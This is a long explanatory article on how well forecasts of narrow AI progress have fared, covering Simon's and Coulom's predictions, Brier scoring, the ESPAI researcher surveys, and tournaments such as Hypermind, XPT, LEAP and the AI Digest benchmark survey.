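# Narrow AI in the next twenty years, and why its progress surprises forecasters

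## Narrow AI and how forecasts about it are scored

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one kind of task, such as proving theorems, reading medical scans or driving a car. Researchers have predicted when AI would make particular advances since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to check the forecasts. Two of the best known are a forecast that was far too optimistic about the following twenty years and one that put an advance ten years away when it took two.

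Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers usually date the line to 1965, the year of his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who consulted the originals of many early predictions for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960. On either date, the deadline had passed by 1985, and machines were still far from that ability.

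The sentences around it are less well known. Simon expected firms to divide work between people and machines by comparative advantage, with each doing what it is relatively best at, even if one is better at everything. He thought people would keep jobs that require adapting to rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that Simon's 1960 predictions about the division of labour had held up remarkably well. Simon was therefore much closer on the work people would still be doing than on machines' abilities, which he got badly wrong.

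The other forecast concerned Go, a board game with about 10^170 possible positions. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, predicted that a program would beat a top professional in about ten years. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to zero in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

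DeepMind has treated the ten-year forecast for Go as roughly the general view. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* describes the win over Fan Hui in its abstract as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away", and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still says AlphaGo came a decade earlier than many experts thought possible. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, knew of no rigorous survey supporting the claim. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength as of 2011 and found that they would reach the best human level in four years, which was off by one year.

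Part of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more computing power than had been reported for any earlier Go program. In DeepMind's tests, hardware alone raised the program's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four. Anyone forecasting from the record of small teams with small machines, as Coulom may have been, would have missed the gain from hardware.

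Experts have sometimes expected too much of AI in games, as well as too little. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### What counts as narrow

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) treats narrow AI as the historical opposite of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its practical test for narrowness is whether people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a system before it works well again after a small change in context. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define narrow systems as those created specifically for one task or class of tasks. AlphaGo fits both descriptions. A widely used scheme by Morris and colleagues ranks systems by performance and generality, and AlphaGo is its standard example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI", with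 skill at the 99th percentile.

The boundary between narrow and general AI was never sharp. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, so it could be called either narrow or slightly general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), replace the two-way split with five levels of generality.

General models have since created a more practical problem for the old definition. DeepMind first reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. In 2025 it reached gold-medal standard with a version of Gemini, its general model, which also writes, codes and interprets images. If "narrow" describes how engineers built the system, the gold-medal result doesn't count as progress in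 narrow AI.

For forecasting, it makes more sense to define narrow AI by its use, as AI used for one kind of task, whether engineers built the system for that task alone or applied a general model to it. One reason is that capabilities are probably easier to forecast than technical solutions, as Muehlhauser (2016) argues in a separate study of AI timelines, because economic incentives are tied more strongly to the capability. A forecaster in 2015 might well have given a sensible date for AI winning an Olympiad medal without foreseeing that the model behind a chatbot would win it.

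### Capability, product and deployment

A forecast about a task can refer to at least three events. The first is capability, when the best existing system can do the task in a test, regardless of its cost or whether anyone can buy it. The second is a product, when other people can obtain a version of the system. The third is deployment, when the people or firms it is meant for use it regularly.

In Go, practical use soon followed the capability. AlphaGo showed the capability in 2016, and in December 2017 DeepMind released a teaching tool that gave win rates for 6,000 openings. *8 years later* (Lee, 2024) reports that by 2024 Go players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. Nobody needed a licence or a new building to do this, and a bad suggestion could at worst lose a player the game.

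AI with modest capabilities can also be widely deployed. In the 1980s companies adopted expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them, R1, configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year. In the same decade, as Muehlhauser reads the record, few experts even discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

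Morris and colleagues exclude deployment from their test of capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), their reason is that legal, ethical and safety constraints can hold back a system that is technically able to do the work. For the same reason, a test result alone does not show when a system will be widely used.

How a forecast should be scored also depends on whether it is about tasks or jobs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked researchers about tasks, meaning anything people are paid to do, and distinguished these from jobs, which are bundles of tasks. An AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing any lawyers. In 2018, their respondents thought AI could already feasibly automate 21.5% of human tasks. That estimate is about what AI could do, so it would be a mistake to check it against employment figures.

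### Where the forecasts come from

Most scorable forecasts come from four kinds of source. Surveys ask AI researchers when they expect particular milestones. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has done this repeatedly since 2016. Tournaments collect probabilities from experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier contests, mostly on geopolitics. The main AI tournaments are the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that began in 2025.

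Prediction platforms let anyone register forecasts, and they score those forecasts over time. Metaculus, the best known, combines its users' answers and gives more weight to users who have been right before. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander cites a comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo between Metaculus and a simple formula that predicts from past frequency alone. Metaculus beat the formula by a margin of 1.25 across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, and by 0.88 on the 56 that concerned AI. Its AI forecasts were therefore useful, though apparently less so than its forecasts in general. The smaller margin may instead mean that the AI questions were harder.

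Trend extrapolation, which Yamashita used, extends the recent course of a measured quantity and does not rely on opinion. The day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage extended the trend in DeepMind's hardware tests to the longer thinking time of a real match and got a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level.

### Median dates

Forecasts of when something will happen usually appear as a single year, the median. For one forecaster, this is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, it is the middle answer. A forecaster with good medians should be too early about as often as too late, so missing by some years does not by itself show that a forecast was bad.

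A forecast of how many years something will take needs a spread, which headlines tend to omit. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do half of all human tasks. The median answers were a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 10 and a 90% chance within 28.5. Counting from 2018, those dates are 2023, 2028 and about 2046. Quoting only 2028 leaves out the 10% chance that it takes until after 2046. Coulom gave no such range with his ten years, so nobody can work out whether he would have put the chance of a win within two years at 30% or 2%.

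Many older forecasts are harder to score than his. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* lists as its first obstacle that forecasters often state long-range predictions too imprecisely to judge their accuracy.

### The Brier score and calibration

When a forecaster states a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

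| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring makes confident errors expensive. A forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 forever, which makes 0.25 the natural mark to beat.

The score also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If events of a certain sort happen with frequency q and the forecaster always says p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second is the uncertainty in the events themselves, which no choice of p can reduce. A forecaster is well calibrated when p and q match, so that about one in ten of the things given 10% happens. Someone who says 10% ten times and sees one event happen averages 0.09. If three of the ten events happen,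 the average rises to 0.25, the same as for saying 50% each time.

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored his own predictions this way. Eleven of his AI forecasts counted towards the score. Seven of them (64%) came true, compared with his average stated confidence of about 70%. Three of the five he had put at 60% came true, as did one of the three at 70%. His calibration was decent, as far as eleven cases can show. His Brier score was 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance.

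His list also shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the choice and wording of the questions. He gave a 95% chance that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017. He called this forecast a freebie, and it added almost nothing to his Brier score. Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

On another item, he was 80% confident that the best system's median score across some fifty Atari video games would reach 300 to 500% of a professional tester's. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier work had. The best result he knew of with computing resources comparable to the earlier work's was 223%. He marked the forecast true because it had not mentioned computing power. His penalty was therefore 0.04, but it would have been 0.64 if he had marked the forecast false.

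### When misses add up to bias

A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.81 for it and will look foolish. But if a forecaster correctly gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, there is still a 65% chance that at least one will happen, so a critic looking for a single embarrassing miss will usually find one. Five or more of the ten happening would suggest poor calibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see that only about once in 600 such sets of ten.

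The same applies to forecasts of dates. If a forecaster's medians are sound, each milestone is equally likely to arrive early or late. A single early arrival is therefore uninformative, but eight out of eight would happen by luck only once in 256 tries. A run like that is evidence of bias, a consistent lean in one direction, even if no single miss was large. Simon and Coulom cannot provide such evidence because each has only one famous miss. Simon's forecast also did not represent the view of his field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought machines with adult human-level intelligence were more than fifty years away.

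The arithmetic works only if the misses are independent, and with general models they often are not. Alexander reports that judges credited ChatGPT alone with five ESPAI milestones. Because a single release met all five, their early arrival is closer to one surprise than to five.

Timing also distorts the count. If a milestone forecast for 2027 arrives in 2023, it counts as early immediately, but if it won't arrive until 2035, it can't count as late until 2027 has passed. A tally made soon after a survey will therefore be biased towards finding that forecasters expected progress to be too slow. When Alexander graded the 2022 round of ESPAI a year later, he found nine milestones early and none late, but the earliest median date on the list was 2024, so none could have been late yet. It is better evidence that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as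 early as they did.

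## What surveys of AI researchers predicted from 2016 to 2024

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest-running large survey of what AI researchers expect from their field. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the first round with three collaborators, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two prestigious machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. Grace has repeated the survey three times with nearly identical questions. She had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when she widened the invitation to six publication venues. The fourth round, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports, but its results did not come out until September 2026.

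Most of the questions are about when a task will become feasible for AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab would choose to. Under this generous definition, a forecast can be right even if nobody builds the system, but anyone checking the forecast can see only what labs have shown.

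The people who answer may not be typical. Researchers who choose a career in AI may expect more of it than others would, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't, and only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted in 2023 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who took part expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample of researchers would therefore have given slightly earlier dates. The survey can't show whether AI researchers expect more of AI than other people do, because it went only to AI researchers.

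### How three answers become one date

In the 2023 survey, each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks from a list of 39, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Half the respondents gave the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each task. The other half gave the chance that AI could do it by three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

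Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, the cumulative gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points. The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set how fast and how steeply it climbs. For each respondent, they chose the curve F that minimized the sum of (p − F(t))² over the three points, where p is the stated probability and t is the number of years. They then took the mean of all the curves at each future year. The published date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%.

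This kind of date can differ from the middle respondent's own. Suppose three researchers put the chance that AI will be able to do a task within ten years at 95%, 45% and 40%. The mean is 60%, so the group's date is less than ten years away, even though two of the three think AI will probably take longer.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always match a respondent's three answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But the group results barely changed when he used curves that match every answer exactly. Replacing the mean of the curves with the median made more difference, and he had very low confidence that either was the better choice.

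### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey covered 32 narrow milestones. In June 2023, Alexander graded them against the panel's median dates and counted six that had come early and six that were late. He concluded that the panel had not been biased toward dates that were too early or too late. Some of his entries follow, with the 2022 panel's dates for the same tasks.

| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI did it, as judged in June 2023 |
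|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft, a strategy video game | 2020 | 2025 | Not yet |
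| Compose a song that could pass for Taylor Swift's | 2026 | 2027 | Not yet |

The panel was better at predicting how many tasks AI would manage than which ones. It expected AI to do 11 of the 32 tasks by 2023, and by Alexander's grading AI had done 11, but only five of those were tasks the panel had expected by then. The six it expected that AI had not done included laundry folding and three video-game tasks. The panel had dated the other six that AI had done to 2026, and five of them involved language or code. In effect, the researchers expected too much progress in games and too little in language, and the two errors cancelled out in the total.

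Judging a few tasks differently would break the tie. When Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts, he dated human-level transcription of accented speech to 2022 and the building of a 3D model from a video to 2021. But when he graded the 2022 forecasts, which described both tasks in the same words, he marked them as not yet done. If they were not done, the 2016 panel underestimated progress on four tasks and overestimated it on six. He also seems to have counted translation among his six late tasks, although its forecast date was 2023 and half of that year remained.

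The result also depends on which date is used as the panel's forecast. Alexander used the median answer to the question about a 50% chance. The organisers fitted and averaged the answers to both kinds of question, and got 2026 for the history essay and 2024 for translation. By those dates, translation was not yet due, and the essay forecast, which Alexander praised as exactly right, was three years too late.

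Levermore (2023) scored the same survey by its probabilities and also found no strong tendency to predict milestones too early or too late. He judged that the panel had expected nine milestones by March 2023 and that ten had happened. The median forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.21. He then recalculated the score with every forecast moved later or sooner by a factor of 1.5. Sooner dates would have improved the score if the panel had consistently been too slow by about that much, but both changes made it worse, raising it to 0.26 with later dates and 0.29 with sooner ones. Because the later dates scored better than the sooner ones, any bias in the forecasts was, by his scoring, probably towards expecting milestones too soon.

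A score of 0.21 is only modestly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Picking at random among 10%, 50% and 90% would average about 0.36, so the panel did know something. Levermore first arrived at 0.19 but then changed his verdicts on two milestones, StarCraft and explaining an AI's moves in a computer game, according to a note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Those changes removed about a third of the panel's lead over a constant 50%.

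Levermore checked only whether someone had publicly met a milestone, but the researchers had predicted when a top lab would be able to meet it within a year. If a well-funded lab could have built a champion at the video game Angry Birds by 2020 but none tried, Levermore's method would count a correct forecast as wrong. This mismatch can only make a task look feasible later than it was. It therefore hides some cases in which the researchers predicted too late a date, so the 2016 panel probably underestimated AI somewhat more than the even split implies.

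### Dates for tasks AI had already done

The 2022 panel gave much worse answers to the same questions. It predicted that AI would reach the poker milestone in 2027, but all three judges who graded the milestones agreed that a program called Pluribus had reached it in 2019 by beating professional players, including a World Series champion. The panel also predicted that AI would be able to group unfamiliar objects into classes in 2025, though according to Alexander it had done so in 2021. The panel made the same mistake about simple programming.

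Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done, and so read the questions as demanding more than they did. Alexander tested this explanation with the five milestones that judges credited to ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed. AI had not yet done these tasks when the researchers answered, so they had no such reason to misread the questions. The panel expected the tasks to take between four and ten years.

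Part of the explanation may be that the survey assigned tasks at random. A specialist in computer vision could easily have been asked to predict when AI would reach a poker milestone without having heard of Pluribus. Many answers therefore came from people with no detailed view of the task, which is consistent with how often the medians were round numbers. In 2016 the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, and in 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them.

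Alexander suspects that respondents choose a length of time that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, and would choose much the same length in any year. The median forecast shift between the 2016 and 2022 surveys was three years later, halfway between the six years expected if respondents always did this and the zero expected if they kept to their earlier forecasts. The order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to master tasks also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which AI mastered them. The panel expected Angry Birds to be beaten soonest, but AI still hadn't beaten it when Alexander wrote.

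This habit would account for much of the difference between the two panels. If researchers say "five to ten years" whatever the date, their forecasts will look well calibrated when progress happens to take that long and far too late when it speeds up. In that case, the 2016 panel's decent score is weak evidence that AI researchers can forecast their field. The two panels were also mostly different people, since only 45 of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016.

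### How the dates moved between rounds

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate follow-up survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. That was at least 15 years earlier than the 2016 forecast, which was first published as 2049 but which Zhang and colleagues give as 2059. They suggest that the change may have been due to progress in language processing with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The 2019 group also expected AI to produce a Top 40 song and assemble any Lego set sooner than the 2016 group had. But the 2022 panel's median date for the song was 2029, three years later than the 2016 panel's.

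The most widely quoted ESPAI forecast is the date when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines would be far beyond narrow AI, but the question has kept the same wording throughout, so comparing the answers over time shows how much the researchers' general outlook has changed. A second question is about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

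| Round | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave the 2022 survey's date for tasks as 2059, which later data cleaning changed to 2060. The date had moved by only one year since the 2016 survey, but it fell by 13 years, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

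Forecasts for single tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 got earlier dates in 2023 and 11 got later ones, and the average date moved one year earlier. Because a year had passed between the rounds, the expected wait fell by about two years. That is a real revision, but a small one given that several milestones had just arrived years before earlier respondents had predicted.

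Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to do most of the 39 tasks within ten years. The exceptions included wiring a new house (17 years) and researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years). AI Impacts summed up the next round, from December 2024, as "sooner than we thought". Yet *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that respondents in that round still expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics, and that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

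### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The two dates in the 2023 results are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. Yet the researchers' date for occupations was 69 years later than their date for tasks, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

It is not a product of curve fitting, since Adamczewski found it in the raw answers.

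| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking of such a job may make the automation of all occupations seem more distant. Respondents may also have pictured physical work more readily when they read "occupation", or estimated when employers would adopt the machines,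 although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

If that last explanation is right, the gap exists partly because respondents expected deployment to be slow. But nobody can tell how much of the gap this explains, so it would be a mistake to read 2047 as the date for capability and 2116 as the date for deployment.

The date of 2116 also poorly describes what individual researchers think. For years such as 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers who were almost sure that machines would be able to do every occupation by then, and another who were almost sure they would not. Averaging their answers gives a date that represents neither group. When he reran the original method, the averaged curve did not reach an 80% chance until 2843.

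Adamczewski's remedy is to combine the answers on tasks and occupations and report a range. His analysis gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, with a median of 2073. Respondents still disagreed widely, and the middle half of them put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The range reflects this disagreement better than either single date, but averaging two inconsistent sets of answers doesn't make the median more likely to be right. He also found that reports of the survey quoted the date for tasks far more often than the later one for occupations, so most readers have seen only the earlier date.

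A subtler change of wording also has a large effect. Respondents who named a year for each probability gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 17 years, while those who named a probability for each year put that point 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which group is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the published 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and 2057. Questions about narrow tasks show the same pattern. For retail sales work, the median answer to one form of the question was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of respondents to the other form named an earlier year for a 50% chance.

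Changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates, because the wording stays fixed and any distortion it causes should be similar each time. Wording does not appear to explain the drop between 2022 and 2023. The predicted date for occupations also moved 48 years earlier. For tasks, the form of the question that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, which was still shorter than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022.

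## What forecasting tournaments predicted

Forecasting tournaments, unlike surveys, pay participants for accuracy, and their organisers write questions with fixed deadlines and exact rules for judging the answers. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set one up on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

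Two of the benchmarks were for language models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, up to professional level, and MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students. When the contest began, the best scores were 44% on MMLU and 7% on MATH. The forecasters expected the best MMLU score to be 57% in June 2022, and it was 68%. Ajeya Cotra (2023) recounts in *Language models surprised us* that they expected 13% on MATH and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best system got 50%, a score they had not expected until 2025.

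Both results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance. The forecasts were much more accurate for the contest's two computer vision tests. The best score for recognising actions in videos was 75%, against a forecast of 73%. The best score for recognising images altered to fool the system was 67%, slightly below the forecast of 70%.

The forecasters missed by so much on MATH partly because of timing. The whole jump came from one paper, on Google's model Minerva, which appeared a day before the deadline. The best score published before it was about 7%. If Google had waited two days, the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic that year and far too pessimistic the next.

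Weak incentives may also have contributed, since the prize money was only about $80 per participant for each benchmark. But better-paid forecasters underestimated progress too. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. They gave it only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 50% by then. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters.

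In July 2022, after Minerva's result was known, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. Scores reached 70% on MATH and 86% on MMLU, both well inside his predicted ranges (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The combined forecast on Metaculus was slightly better than his. The Hypermind forecasters were badly wrong about MMLU again, with a median of about 72%. Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing models would already have been enough to reach 74%.

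### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed groups. They could revise their forecasts during the process. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

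Many questions had deadlines in 2050 or 2100, too late to pay participants for being right. The institute therefore also paid bonuses for writing arguments that persuaded others and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that the arguments were meant to make other people's forecasts more accurate. With the second bonus, the institute wanted to find out whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also make reliable long-range forecasts. Few participants changed their minds despite the money, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

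Discussion did not always give forecasters better information. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Cotra's essay, noted that experts lowered their forecasts of future spending on AI training after talking to superforecasters. Both groups came to expect that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. In 2023, Cotra thought a training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

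By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Three concerned the language benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores AI later achieved.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
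|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts' forecasts were reasonable, especially since the same general models raised all three scores. The superforecasters' forecasts are harder to defend, and they assigned an even lower probability to AI's 2025 gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Some superforecasters may not have known about the latest results. Steinhardt found that in the tournament's first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50% around the time they answered. They later raised their forecasts, but these stayed below the experts'.

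### Trend lines and hydrogen

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with those of two simple formulas. One predicted that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either formula over all the settled questions. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

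Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks. The comparison is therefore a good reason to check any forecast against the trend, but it does not show that a trend line would have predicted the jump on MATH.

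The climate questions rule out one easy explanation for the low AI forecasts, which is that superforecasters are cautious about all new technology.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

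The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Their AI forecasts may have been better partly because experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field. Their knowledge of AI probably helped too, but two fields are too few to separate the effects.

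The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so the scores are also no guide to whose forecasts about the distant future to believe.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT's forecasts were about three years old when the institute scored them. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys its members every month for three years. One of its leaders is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the idea of superforecasters. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly regarded analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, and wondered what made them experts.

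LEAP has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. It also has about 1,400 members of the public, according to a summary of the institute's launch announcement. Some of the superforecasters earned the title in a tournament run for American intelligence agencies. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered the panel's second survey, in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

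This design fixes two weaknesses of the surveys of AI researchers. LEAP returns to the same panel, so a change in its median is more likely to mean that people have changed their minds. All three groups also answer the same questions, so their scores can be compared. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its purpose as mapping the full range of views on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects.

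Careful design has not eliminated wording problems. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents had probably misread a long question about AI progress. The question asked them to predict how the panel would later judge that progress, not how likely the progress was. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that the main findings stood.

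### A survey that came close

In one survey, forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores quite well a year ahead. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. During those weeks OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored far higher than its predecessors on some of the benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results.

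| Benchmark | Best score at the time, including o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

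The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too optimistic on one and too pessimistic on two. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but later raised that score to 72.6%, so the forecast missed by about 13 points. On Cybench, the forecasters predicted a rise of 27 points, but the score rose by 47. Some had assumed that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

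Forecasters who expected especially fast progress were also too optimistic about SWE-bench. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI research soon becomes automated, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, as the AI Futures Project acknowledged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Recent experience seems to explain why these forecasts were better more than their one-year horizon does. The forecasters of 2021 had seen hardly any progress on MATH, while those of late 2024 had watched benchmark scores climb for three years, and many of them saw o3's results before answering. Steinhardt's own forecasts also became accurate right after a large surprise. A one-year horizon does leave less time for errors to grow, but it can't be the main reason, because the first deadline in Steinhardt's contest was less than a year away and the forecasters' MATH prediction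 was still off by a factor of four.

The survey also attracted people who expected a lot from AI. Half of the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone that researchers in the 2023 ESPAI survey put at 2047. Expecting fast progress may have kept the group as a whole from guessing too low, but respondents who expected the milestone by 2030 were no more accurate about the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

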